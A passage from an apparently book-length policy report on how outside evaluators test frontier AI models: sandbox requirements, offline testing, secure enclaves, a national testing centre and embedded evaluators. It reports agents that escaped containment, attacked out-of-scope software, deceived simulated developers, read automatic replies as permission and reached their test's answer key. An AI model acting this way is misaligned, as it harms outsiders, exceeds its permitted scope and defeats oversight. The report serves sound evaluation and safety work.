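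Anthropic said its internal systems would have flagged the July behaviour immediately. That may be true, but the company found its own three cases by searching through old runs, which suggests nothing had flagged them at the time. AISI had been testing frontier companies' internal monitors and published its early lessons on 23 July. Two days later, its own agents misbehaved with no purpose-built monitor watching them. In December, AISI reported that several of the properties that make models possible to monitor were weakening, so a monitor that works today will need retesting with every major model.

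**Test design.** AISI is adding checks that each task is correctly described and that a model can solve it by the intended route, because there is good reason to think that near-impossible tasks make models more likely to break the rules. These checks take staff time, and the second is hard to apply to a range like Zero Energy, which had no intended route. Such a range can still be safe to use, but it needs stronger containment than one with a known solution.

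An agent also needs a proper answer when it asks whether something is allowed. In a later AISI test, GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before an attack and got an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. Refusing by default would be safer, though it might end some runs early.

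**Decisions about risk.** AISI said it had also improved how it makes decisions about risk during evaluations. Several of the other failures happened because the institute kept applying a judgment it had made about weaker models, and this change addresses that. Each new model now calls for a fresh decision, which uses up some of the few days a developer may allow for testing.

By October, AISI had resumed most but not all of its tests. In August, it had started searching its past evaluations for similar behaviour and was planning an independent review by METR, whose scope the two were still discussing. Anthropic's agreement with METR was further along when Anthropic described it, and gave METR eight weeks, with an option to extend, and wide access to transcripts and staff.

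### The minimum for a secure test environment

The requirements below follow from what went wrong at AISI and the companies. Most are easy to check, and a developer could reasonably ask to see the results before it provides a model with its safeguards off.

| Requirement | Failure that shows the need | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| No route to the public internet unless someone has approved it for that test | AISI's open connection | Read the approval and the list of permitted sites |
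| Proof that the isolation works | Anthropic's and Irregular's configuration errors | Try to reach an outside address from the agent's own machine before each set of runs |
| Simulated names that cannot lead to real sites | The website that Irregular's test reached | Look up every name from inside the range |
| At least two independent barriers | The flaw in OpenAI's proxy | Have a skilled tester, or a model, attack each barrier separately |
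| Separate runs that cannot leave messages for each other | The accounts that later agents reused at AISI | Plant a marker in one run and look for it in another |
| A monitor that can stop a run, with a person on call | Three days of unnoticed activity at AISI | Stage a forbidden action and time the response |
| A saved record of the exact configuration and everything the agent did | Anthropic's search of 141,000 runs | Pick an old run and reconstruct it |

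The requirement to keep runs separate protects the test results as well as the public. If one agent can pass accounts or hints to the next, the tester can no longer treat the runs as independent, so the calculations in the last chapter are no longer valid.

SC Media argues for saving a record of the test configuration. A company that has paid for a test may learn three months later that the environment was faulty and want to know whether its own runs were affected. Without the record, nobody can tell. The record would also help governments compare incidents. On 16 October, NIST, the NSA and CISA published voluntary practices for "control incidents", in which a highly capable agent breaks the limits on its task without anyone instructing it to. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* argues that countries also need a common format for reporting near misses, and AISI's failed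 attack would be a good first case to report.

An institute also needs to know in advance whom to contact. AISI had to contact GitHub, the affected users and both developers. In October, the British government said it was working with AISI and the NCSC on how to respond to incidents involving AI agents (Tech.eu, *AI minister calls on AI frontier labs to ramp up safety*, 2026).

An institute can still test closed models. The model can run on the developer's servers and exchange text with the institute's control software, while the commands it writes run on a separate machine with no connection to real systems. "Offline" here means that the agent's commands can't reach the internet, even though the model runs elsewhere.

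### Whether offline tests understate what models can do

The main objection to testing agents without internet access is that real attackers have it. An agent without it can't read the latest security research, fetch an unusual tool or trick a real employee, so it may fail at tasks it could complete in the real world. This concern is serious, and AISI used permissive settings to avoid false reassurance.

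The objection doesn't apply when the model succeeds, because success shows that the model can do the task, as *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out. Only failures need to be checked again, so no online test was needed to establish that the Astra models could get into Zero Energy.

Internet access can also make a score misleadingly high. OpenAI's agents broke into the company that held the answers to their test. If they had got the answers without being noticed, their scores would have measured their skill at finding answers, and the testers might have mistaken that for skill at the original tasks.

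Testers can reproduce much of the internet inside the sandbox. Google's *Mirror Dimension for Agents* describes how the company tests browsing agents on thousands of simulated websites. When the agent types an ordinary web address, a local proxy sends it to a copy of the site, so no strange address gives the test away. Every run starts from the same clean state. Google built its version for everyday tasks such as finding a video. A version for hacking tests would take much more work, because it would need working copies of code repositories and software registries, as well as simulated versions of the people who run them.

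AISI has already shown that part of it is possible. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) describes the institute's fully simulated test, which was based on earlier incidents. With its cyber classifiers off, GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on software outside the test's scope in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did. Astra created fake identities and deceived simulated developers, much as Mythos 5 had done to real ones. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack. AISI ran this test before Astra's release in September, so its riskiest tests were probably on hold at the time.

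The institute says the test's main weakness is that the model may have noticed it was in a simulation. It is hard to say which way this would push the result, because a model that thinks no real people are involved might attack more freely than it would outside, while one that thinks it is being tested might behave better. This matters a great deal when measuring what a model is inclined to do, but less when measuring what it can do, as long as it keeps trying.

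Simulation is weakest at finding unexpected failures. AISI could build this test because it already knew what to look for, and it calls the search for new kinds of failure "an urgent and open technical question". The July incident was one such unexpected failure, and AISI learned of it because the test had internet access. But what an institute learns doesn't justify experimenting on people without their consent, and the maintainer might accept the code next time.

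A reasonable compromise is to run every dangerous test offline first and consider a live connection only if the model fails and there is a specific reason to blame the missing internet. Testers could then add the missing tool or document to the sandbox and rerun the test. If that isn't enough, they could allow downloads from a short list of sites while someone with the authority to stop the run watches. They could also measure how much being offline affects the results by running a weaker, safer model on the same range with and without a connection, although the gap might be different for a stronger model.

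The institute may not get to make this decision alone. After the summer's incidents, OpenAI said it would review outside testers' requests for internet access, along with the conditions for stopping a run. OpenAI has good reason to do so, because its model would be doing any damage, but the review also gives the developer control over one more condition of the test. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* calls for an urgent discussion of common standards for internet access in pre-deployment tests. If those standards applied equally to the developer's own testers, OpenAI could still refuse an unsafe request, but it would have to refuse its own staff on the same grounds.

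## Testing inside a secure enclave

A sandbox protects outsiders from the model, but the developer and the evaluator also want protection from each other. The developer wants to keep its weights secret and the evaluator wants to keep its test questions secret, so in most tests one side has to give the other access to what it wants to protect.

An evaluator that sends its questions through an API can't check whether the developer keeps them, and even an accidental leak would spoil the test. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence of leaked test data in roughly half of 31 models. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing arrangements protect evaluators' secrets particularly badly.

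A secure enclave is hardware that runs agreed code on data the machine's operator can't read. It could protect both the developer's weights and the evaluator's questions, because each side sends in its own data and only the agreed result comes out.

### How an enclave works

Intel and AMD make server processors that can run enclaves, and Nvidia has added the same protection, called confidential computing, to its recent AI chips. The chip maker burns secret numbers into each processor during manufacture, and the processor uses them to derive a private key for signing messages. The maker publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.

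When an enclave starts, the processor creates a second, temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. The key stays inside the hardware, which destroys it when the enclave stops. An employee of the cloud company who copied the memory would get only scrambled data.

The two sides also need to know which program will handle their data. They find out through attestation, a signed proof from the hardware of exactly which code it ran. As each layer of software loads, the machine computes a hash of it, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software. The processor then signs the list of hashes. Each side checks the signed report before sending any data:

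1. It sends the enclave a random number that must appear in the report, so that nobody can reuse an old report.
2. It checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate.
3. It compares the hashes with the ones it expects. If the source code is public, it can build the software itself and work out what the hashes should be.
4. It encrypts its data with a key from the report, so that only this enclave can read the data.

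Matching hashes show which program is running, but someone still has to read its code, because the attestation would be valid even if the program copied the questions to the developer. The software therefore has to block remote logins and every way of sending data out except the agreed one.

### The trial by OpenMined, AISI and Anthropic

In 2024, OpenMined, a non-profit that develops open-source software for this kind of work, tried the method with AISI and Anthropic. Both sides used public material in place of their secrets. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an old OpenAI model, and AISI supplied five entries from CAMEL-bio, a set of biology questions and answers. The enclave ran in Microsoft's cloud, on an AMD processor and an Nvidia H100 chip.

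*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes the procedure. AISI and Anthropic each kept their material on their own server and offered a mock version with the same format but invented contents. A researcher wrote the test using the mock versions, then submitted the code with rules for how it could use the real material and who would see the result. Staff on both sides read and approved the code.

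Attestation services run by Microsoft and Nvidia checked the signed hashes. The two servers then sent the weights and the questions to the enclave over encrypted connections. The enclave ran the test, returned the result to the researcher who had proposed it, and shut down.

*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) reports that the enclave's certificates proved it had run only the code both sides had approved. Anthropic could read AISI's code but not the questions, and AISI didn't get the weights.

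Beers and Toner say the evaluation took under two hours once the model and the questions were in the enclave, but the people who ran the trial report that the whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Transferring the material, running the test and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds of computer time. The participants spent the other 96% of the time writing the test and agreeing on it, even though they were all on the same call.

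OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019 in sizes from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. The accounts of the trial don't include the size Anthropic supplied, but Kimi K3 has about 1,900 times as many parameters as even the largest GPT-2.

The trial showed that a government institute and a company could agree on a computation and run it in an enclave. It did not test whether either would trust the enclave with something valuable, as OpenMined later acknowledged in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. The researcher could also see GPT-2's full architecture, which the developer of a closed model would want to hide. The trial used only five questions and one chip, so it showed little about how well the method would work for a long test or a large model.

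Beers and Toner concluded that companies could no longer use privacy, security and intellectual property as conclusive excuses for refusing access. That conclusion was too strong for a trial in which nobody had anything to lose. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues more cautiously said that such methods needed to become significantly more efficient before they would be viable for frontier models.

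### From GPT-2 to Gemini

On 27 March, NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) announced a research agreement between the American institute, CAISI, and OpenMined to develop tests that keep the data, the model or the questions confidential. It mentions national security as a possible reason for secrecy, but its examples of what to measure are effects on workers and productivity. The announcement names no developer or model, so it is better evidence that CAISI is interested in such tests than that it has changed how it tests frontier models.

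In August, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced a larger trial, in which outsiders tested one of Google's own models in an enclave. The model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, is a small member of a family that Google launched in 2025. It ran on a single H100 with 80 GB of memory, so its weights probably took up less space than that. Google calls the model "frontier class", though larger and newer models fit that description better.

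This time both sides had something to lose, because AVERI, the non-profit research institute where Brundage works, used questions that no model had processed before. The questions came from the reserve of AILuminate, a safety test run by the industry consortium MLCommons, and covered subjects such as cyberattacks, self-harm and chemical and nuclear weapons. AVERI's staff decrypted the answers and graded them. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate test with its own private questions about content that would be harmful in Singapore. The technical report on the trial gives no scores.

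Unlike GPT-2's code, the code that runs a frontier model may be secret, and an evaluator can hardly approve code it isn't allowed to read. OpenMined's answer is to let the developer redact parts of the code, provided those parts use only functions on an agreed list. These functions do basic operations, such as adding two tables of numbers, and can't send anything out of the enclave. The evaluator can then be fairly sure that the redacted code won't leak the test questions, without learning how the model works.

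Google did not fully manage this for Gemini, because rewriting the model to use only open-source functions would have taken too much engineering. AVERI knowingly accepted that it could neither inspect all the code nor confine it to the list.

Google also owned the cloud and ran the service that verified the attestation. An enclave's user has to trust that the cloud provider and the chip maker won't conspire against them, and in this trial the cloud provider was also the company that wasn't supposed to see the questions. Outsiders also couldn't fully reproduce the builds of the enclave's operating system. Trask and colleagues, many of whom work for Google or OpenMined, acknowledge that the arrangement required more trust in Google.

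A government could insist on testing in another company's cloud with an independent verification service. Google would then have to send Gemini's weights to a competitor's data centre and rely on encryption to protect them, which would better test its confidence in enclaves.

### Running a frontier model on many chips

The early enclaves were very slow for this work because they had no AI chips. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) ran three standard tests on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, in an enclave on an ordinary processor. The model produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on an AI chip without an enclave. Each token cost 48 times as much, based on the prices in the paper's results table. (The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times matches the cost on the processor without an enclave.) The model also had to be compressed to fit into memory,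 which probably contributed to a fall in its score on a general knowledge test from 58.9% to 51.4%.

Current AI chips have almost eliminated the loss of speed from running inside a secure enclave, at least within one machine. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares the same work with and without the enclave's protection on a machine with eight Nvidia B200 chips.

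| Work | Loss of speed with protection on |
|---|---|
| Running a 229-billion-parameter model on four chips | About 1.5% |
| Running the same model on eight chips | About 3% |
| Running a model with poorly configured software | 30–40% |
| Training on eight chips | 10–13% |

Most of the avoidable slowdown comes from the way the main processor sends instructions to the AI chips. Encryption adds about 12 microseconds to each instruction, and a model may need well over a hundred instructions to produce its next piece of text. In one experiment, sending 181 instructions separately made each step take 2.4 times as long as it did without protection. When the software combined them into one package, the slowdown fell to 4%.

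The links between chips are harder to speed up. A large model is split across several chips that exchange partial results, and the machine has to encrypt this traffic too. The slowdown depends on how much time the chips spend communicating, so it is larger on eight chips than on four, and larger still in training. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, so an independent replication would be useful, but they report that Nvidia also found low single-digit percentage slowdowns.

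They did not measure links between machines, which the largest models need. Eight B200s have about 1.46 TB of usable memory. The 1.05-trillion-parameter model from the chapter on open weights would fit at one byte per parameter, with about 0.4 TB to spare. Kimi K3 would need at least two machines at the same precision. At half a byte per parameter, it would just fit on one, leaving only about 64 GB for the text it was processing and everything else. Trask and colleagues describe encrypted clusters of many machines as the next milestone, so the 3% figure may not apply to a very large closed model.

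### Side channels and trust in the chip maker

Encryption hides a message's contents but not necessarily its timing or size. An observer who can measure these may be able to infer something about the data through this "side channel". In their account of the 2024 trial, Trask and colleagues warn that the timing of traffic between chips in a large cluster could reveal a model's design. If the developer runs the cluster, the evaluator is more exposed, because the length and timing of the answers could give clues to its questions.

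In protected mode, Nvidia's chips disable precise timers and some diagnostic tools to make spying harder. This also makes it harder for honest testers to find out why a run is slow.

Researchers have broken enclaves through side channels and by tampering with memory. Attestation shows which firmware version a machine is running, so each side can refuse to use a version with a publicly known flaw, but it doesn't protect against a flaw that only the attacker knows about.

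Both sides also have to trust the chip maker. If its secret keys leaked, an attacker could forge attestations. The lowest layers of a processor's software are closed-source, so no outsider can rebuild and check them. Trask and colleagues note that these layers are the same for every customer, which makes it hard to use them against one particular evaluator.

A secure enclave is probably good enough for private questions about harmful content. A government would need more assurance before using questions based on secret intelligence, which US agencies now keep inside classified facilities. Britain would also have to trust foreign chipmakers, since Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American.

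Schnabl and colleagues point out that running a test on several makers' enclaves makes the result more trustworthy, because a reader needs to trust only one of them. But it also makes the secrets less safe, because each enclave holds a copy and a flaw in any one could expose them.

### Which tests suit an enclave

| Test | Suitability | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed set of questions | Good | Both sides approve the code once, and only the results leave |
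| Fixed white-box measurement | Good | The evaluator gets the measurement without getting the weights |
| Further training on a secret example | Good for small adapters | The developer doesn't see the example |
| Open-ended red-teaming | Poor | Each new method may need approval, and the developer can't watch for misuse |
| Long agent runs | Poor | The model needs tools and networks outside the enclave |

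Fixed tests are safest when they produce only a small result. If a program reports only how many of 500 answers were correct, it has 501 possible results, so each run can reveal at most nine bits. A malicious program would need roughly 900 billion runs to smuggle out one terabyte of weights that way. A test that returns full answers or large sets of activations needs much closer inspection.

White-box tests could benefit most, because developers are so reluctant to allow them outside an enclave. An evaluator could run a deception probe on a closed model without holding the weights. The evaluator could also train the model on a correct example to counter sandbagging, as AISI did with Llama, and keep the example secret from the developer. Training an adapter for the 1.05-trillion-parameter model might barely fit on one B200 machine, but full training would need about a dozen, connected by links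 whose overhead nobody has yet measured.

An enclave can also help show that the public gets the model that the government tested. Schnabl and colleagues' system publishes a signed record linking the hash of the weights to the test and its score. If the developer also runs the public model in enclaves, users can check that the hashes match. Without that check, a developer could put a weaker model in the test enclave and release a stronger one, and the signed record would still be valid.

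Red-teamers look for unexpected weaknesses and change their methods as they learn. At the 2024 trial's pace of about 27 minutes per agreement, 100 changes of method would take 45 hours of joint meetings, and real secrets would probably slow the process further. The two sides could instead approve a simple chat program once and let the testers type whatever they liked. But the developer would then be letting people use a model, perhaps with its safeguards off, without seeing their conversations. As in a classified test, the developer's engineers also couldn't help explain a strange answer.

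The approval process also gives the developer a veto over every test, so Beers and Toner want legislation to make companies accept important research they would rather refuse. An enclave makes deeper access safer for the developer, but it doesn't give the evaluator a right to that access.

Agent runs are difficult to test inside an enclave because the agent writes its own commands as it goes, and those commands have to reach a cyber range. Each connection out of the enclave is a possible leak. The two sides could put the range inside an enclave as well, but they would also have to include the live monitor and agree on what it could report to the staff on call. Speed is a minor problem, since a 3% loss would add about half an hour to a 15-hour run on Zero Energy.

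Trask and colleagues speculate that enclaves could make cyber tests safer, because if a model altered its own weights or sandbox, the hash would no longer match and the machine would halt. That would work only if the enclave kept checking during the run, but the attestation they describe takes the hashes as the software loads. It also wouldn't stop a model from misusing a permitted connection, as AISI's agents did in July, because that doesn't require changing anything inside the enclave.

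## Who should hold the weights: a national centre or evaluators inside the company

The Google model that outsiders tested in a secure enclave in 2026 fitted on a single chip. Until enclaves can handle the largest models, a government that wants white-box access has to take a copy of the weights into its own building or send testers into the developer's. The Federation of American Scientists has published a plan for such a government building. Anthropic and OpenAI have begun letting private evaluators work inside their own buildings.

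### The plan for a national centre

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes expanding CAISI into a much larger body, "CAISI+", which would stay in the Commerce Department. It would test frontier models for dangerous abilities and for deceptive or power-seeking behaviour, warn the president about urgent AI threats, and fund research on keeping AI systems reliable and under control. By law, its director would be the president's principal adviser on AI risks and could call emergency meetings of senior national security officials.

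The centre would need 128 to 512 of the best AI chips, a range the federation took from other researchers. By the arithmetic in the chapter on open weights, 128 chips could barely hold a model of about a trillion parameters for full further training, while 512 could also hold Kimi K3. Both numbers are small compared with the 200,000 chips in xAI's Colossus cluster, because testing a model takes far less computing than building it.

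The chips for the most sensitive work would sit in an air-gapped facility, which has no network connection to the outside world. Testers would use it when they needed a model's full weights or secret data, such as information about nuclear weapons. They would run less sensitive tests on computers at the Energy Department's national laboratories.

The federation wants the centre to have 80 to 150 technical staff, with special hiring rules and competitive pay. It estimates that the centre would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run. Even the cheapest version would need almost seven times CAISI's annual budget. The federation says a standard Energy Department supercomputing facility costs $400 million to $600 million to build.

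The federation hoped the centre would be fully working by early 2027. CAISI has gone through two directors in 2026 and has reportedly lost permission to publish its assessments. The schedule was already optimistic, because construction of the secure facility would not begin until 12 to 18 months into the plan, and the federation expects the design to need new security research first.

The plan also doesn't give the centre a right to anyone's weights. The federation asks the White House to study whether existing laws, such as the Defense Production Act, let the government demand access to models, and to tell Congress where new laws are needed. Without such a law, the centre could have secure storage but no weights to keep in it.

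### What a government gains from its own copy

When a government holds a model on its own hardware, the developer can't update it halfway through a test, quietly replace it with a compressed version or take it away. If an American centre had held its own copies of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its testers could have kept testing them when Anthropic cut off every user in June 2026. Testers could also return to a model after an incident, or when they had better methods, as researchers already do with open-weight models.

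Custody also keeps the questions private, and for some classified tests a government may have no other choice.

Khan (2026) argues in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that, because there are only about five frontier developers, a government could assess their models faster and more independently than a private testing industry that would have to be built from scratch. She agrees with OpenAI that the American government has intelligence, weapons expertise and secure computers that no company can match. But she warns that agencies don't yet have workable arrangements for clearances and data-sharing, and that setting these up could be harder than gathering the intelligence. Agencies would still need these arrangements if the government built a national testing centre.

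A copy also goes out of date, so the centre would need a new one with each release, along with proof that it matched the model the public was using.

Weights reveal little about how a developer trained the model, so a government with a copy but no training records would be in much the same position as the blue team in AISI's sandbagging contest.

### RAND's five security levels

The federation wants the centre's core facility to meet Security Level 5, the highest level on a scale that the American research organisation RAND introduced in *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024). RAND defined each level by which attackers the defences could probably stop.

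| Level | Attackers | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One capable person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for an opportunity | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking agencies, in routine operations | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million |
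| SL5 | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion |

SL5 is meant to stop operations with a hundred times the money and ten times the people of those SL4 is designed for. RAND expected even SL5 defences to stop only most of these operations.

Companies publish little that would let an outsider place them on this scale. The federation cites researchers at Gladstone AI, a security consultancy, who concluded that neither existing data centres nor AI companies were secure enough to stop a determined state from stealing a model. When Anthropic strengthened its protections in May 2025, it aimed to keep out criminals and corporate spies but not states that singled the company out, which roughly matches SL3. Both assessments are old for this field, and companies may have improved since then.

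Attackers have improved too. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw. An SL5 facility would therefore have to withstand attacks from the model inside it as well as from foreign spies. Attacks by the model were a more remote concern when RAND designed the scale.

The federation wants security research and procurement for an SL5 facility to start in the first six months of its plan because both take a long time. It says that if a secure enough facility isn't built in time, the centre could not hold models' weights without an unacceptable risk of theft. The case for giving the centre custody therefore depends on a security standard that no AI company has been publicly shown to meet.

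### Why a second copy adds risk

RAND advised companies, among other things, to keep weights on a small number of closely monitored systems and to let fewer people access them. Giving a government its own copy goes against both recommendations.

Suppose that in a given year thieves have a 2% chance of stealing a model from its developer and a 5% chance of stealing it from a government centre. If the two risks are independent, the chance that the model gets stolen from at least one of them is

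1 − (0.98 × 0.95) = 6.9%

These percentages are invented, but a second copy of the weights cannot lower the risk, whatever the real figures are. Even a flawless government centre would leave it at 2%, because guarding the second copy does not protect the first.

Each site also needs its own administrators, technicians and guards, and a foreign intelligence service has to recruit only one of them. A centre that tested every major American model would be a better target than any single company, since one break-in could yield several companies' models. The centre would probably also hold versions with their safeguards removed, which are the most useful to a thief.

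Attackers already target evaluators, and they would have much more to gain if evaluators held model weights. METR disclosed that attackers stole one of its API keys in 2026 and later systematically probed its public systems. The key only gave access to public models, and METR believes it lost no sensitive information.

An extra copy of the weights adds less risk of theft when many copies already exist. If a company serves a model from a dozen data centres, one more copy behind an air gap may add little. But a pre-deployment evaluation involves an unreleased model, which the developer may keep on only a few machines, so an extra copy could add more risk.

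The centre could reduce the danger by holding one model at a time and erasing it after the test. But it would give up the chance to retest the model, which is one of the main reasons to have a copy.

### Limits on outgoing data

A thief on the network still has to get the file out, and weights are very large. The model with 1.05 trillion parameters takes up 1.05 terabytes at one byte each, or 8.4 trillion bits:

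- At 1 gigabit a second, 8.4 trillion bits take 8,400 seconds, about 2.3 hours.
- At 1 megabit a second, they take 8.4 million seconds, about 97 days.

The slower connection gives defenders time to notice a theft. In July 2026, AISI's general monitoring took up to three days to detect what its agents were doing. In three days, a thief could send the whole model about 30 times over the gigabit connection, but only about 3% of it over the megabit one.

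Such a limit would barely affect most tests, because text takes up little data. Twelve simultaneous runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on AISI's hardest range would use about 950,000 tokens a minute. At four bytes a token, which is about right for English, sending every token out of the building would take half a megabit a second. Activations are far bigger, so testers would have to analyse them inside and send out only the results.

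Anthropic introduced preliminary limits of this kind in its May 2025 protections. Such limits work best when they apply to the building's total outgoing traffic, since a thief could otherwise use several connections. A thief could also compress the weights to half a byte per parameter, which would cut the 97 days to about 49.

None of this stops an insider from copying the weights onto a portable drive, so an air-gapped centre would have to search people and control every device that can store data, as classified facilities already do.

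### What a government might do with the model

Developers also have to consider that the government might use the model for something other than testing. The agency best qualified to test a model's hacking ability may be one whose job is to hack foreign networks. If that agency has a copy with the safeguards removed, on a network the developer can't see, the developer has to trust it to use the model only for testing.

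This is a realistic worry, since national security agencies are already adopting frontier models for their own work. They can get these models through ordinary contracts, which may restrict their use. An agency could use a copy delivered for testing to get around those restrictions. Executive Order 14409 allows for limits on use but leaves them to the unpublished framework.

Congress could require the centre to log every use of a model and let an inspector from outside the agency read the logs. That would probably deter casual misuse, but it would do less to stop a president who wanted to use the model and could replace the inspector.

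A testing centre could also come under the influence of the companies it tests. OpenAI's blueprint for federal legislation, which Khan analyses, would have CAISI develop its test methods with developers. Khan accepts that this would quickly fill a gap in the government's knowledge, but she warns that a body able to revise its own standards is always open to influence from whoever has the most technical skill, which for now is the developers. She would rather the government acquire the skills itself and be required to consult the public and give reasons whenever it changes a binding rule.

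Under the same blueprint, a weak centre could appear to endorse a release it had hardly examined. CAISI must evaluate a model before launch, but it could not block the launch, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed the deadline.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Testers who work in the developer's building don't need a second copy of the weights. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for this arrangement in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay he published in September 2026. He wanted every frontier company to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. They would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training methods and the finished models. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying they could check this "at the level of nuts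 and bolts".

Amodei committed Anthropic to the arrangement without waiting for its competitors. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it "a great idea" and wrote that "we will do the same", according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had desks, company computers and access to internal systems, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They have roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but can't see customers' data, legally privileged material or model architecture.

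Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, but that Anthropic says it will generally try to share details when the stakes justify it. METR's team at Anthropic also works separately from the rest of METR, and even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work.

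Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require narrow redactions, and METR can object to these in public without revealing what Anthropic removed.

Other evaluators get less access than METR, which is in the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is setting up. In the lowest tier, evaluators investigate a narrow question and need permission to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, started in this tier by reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. In the middle tier, evaluators see more and can publish without permission, subject to redactions.

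If METR's access works as Anthropic describes it, the six evaluators can learn how the company trained a model, which internal tests the model failed, and what happened when it misbehaved on the company's computers. They could not learn these things from a copy of the weights.

### OpenAI's narrower pilot

OpenAI announced its own version on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It signed agreements with four outside groups. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes the terms at length.

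| Evaluator | What it examines | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; two published reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the assessment METR had proposed; a second one, on monitoring, still under discussion |
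| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; a longer follow-up intended for early 2027 |
| Goodfire | Models' internals during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published |

OpenAI said the groups would see "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", such as source code, training data and saved versions of models, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. That is more access than most outside testers have ever had, but less than Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's, and Transluce had no obvious reason to belittle a deal it had just signed. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the pilot much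 more restrictive than the pledge.

thezvi adds that the evaluators can't read Slack, where OpenAI's staff talk to each other, and that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. In Amodei's essay that was the evaluators' main job.

Three former OpenAI safety researchers closely involved in METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack said the terms would make it easy for the company to hide things. thezvi reports that OpenAI had recently fired all three, ostensibly for sharing information improperly in an outside safety collaboration. The firings may affect their view of the company, and may also make current employees more careful about what they tell an evaluator.

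Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI approves members of the evaluation teams and can choose which employees they meet. (Mother Jones' parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) Screening people who will work near unreleased models is sensible, and RAND would recommend it. Choosing whom evaluators may interview is much harder to defend on security grounds, because it lets a company keep them away from worried employees.

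Transluce has at least published its terms, and it will report which requests for access OpenAI approved and which it refused. NIST announced less about its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. Transluce will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which may be the company's most capable.

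Time could be the tighter limit. Three METR researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI for their investigation of the Hugging Face attack. According to Mother Jones, they had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which they admitted had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers".

### Who picks the evaluators, and who pays

METR takes no money from AI companies and is funded by donations and public money, including some from AISI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. In August 2026, METR said it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. That is about seven times CAISI's annual budget and slightly more than the annual running cost of the cheapest version of the national centre.

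Transluce isn't taking payment from OpenAI either, though OpenAI covers its computing costs. OpenAI therefore influences how much testing Transluce can do, as a company does when it gives an evaluator free tokens for a cyber range.

Other evaluators have closer ties. Anthropic said in September that its first embedded evaluator would be Faculty, which belongs to the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic and Accenture have each committed at least $1 billion to develop new safeguards together. Yet according to Clubic, Anthropic requires evaluators not to depend on it financially, and it is hard to see how Faculty meets that requirement. thezvi reports that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion, and thinks Goodfire's project looks much like contract work.

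The companies also choose who evaluates them, and in the autumn they wanted a say in what the evaluators published. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, two people familiar with the talks said that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, weeks after both had endorsed evaluators' independence. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied that it wanted to approve whole reports. By 15 October, METR had much better terms, perhaps because it had enough funding to turn down worse ones.

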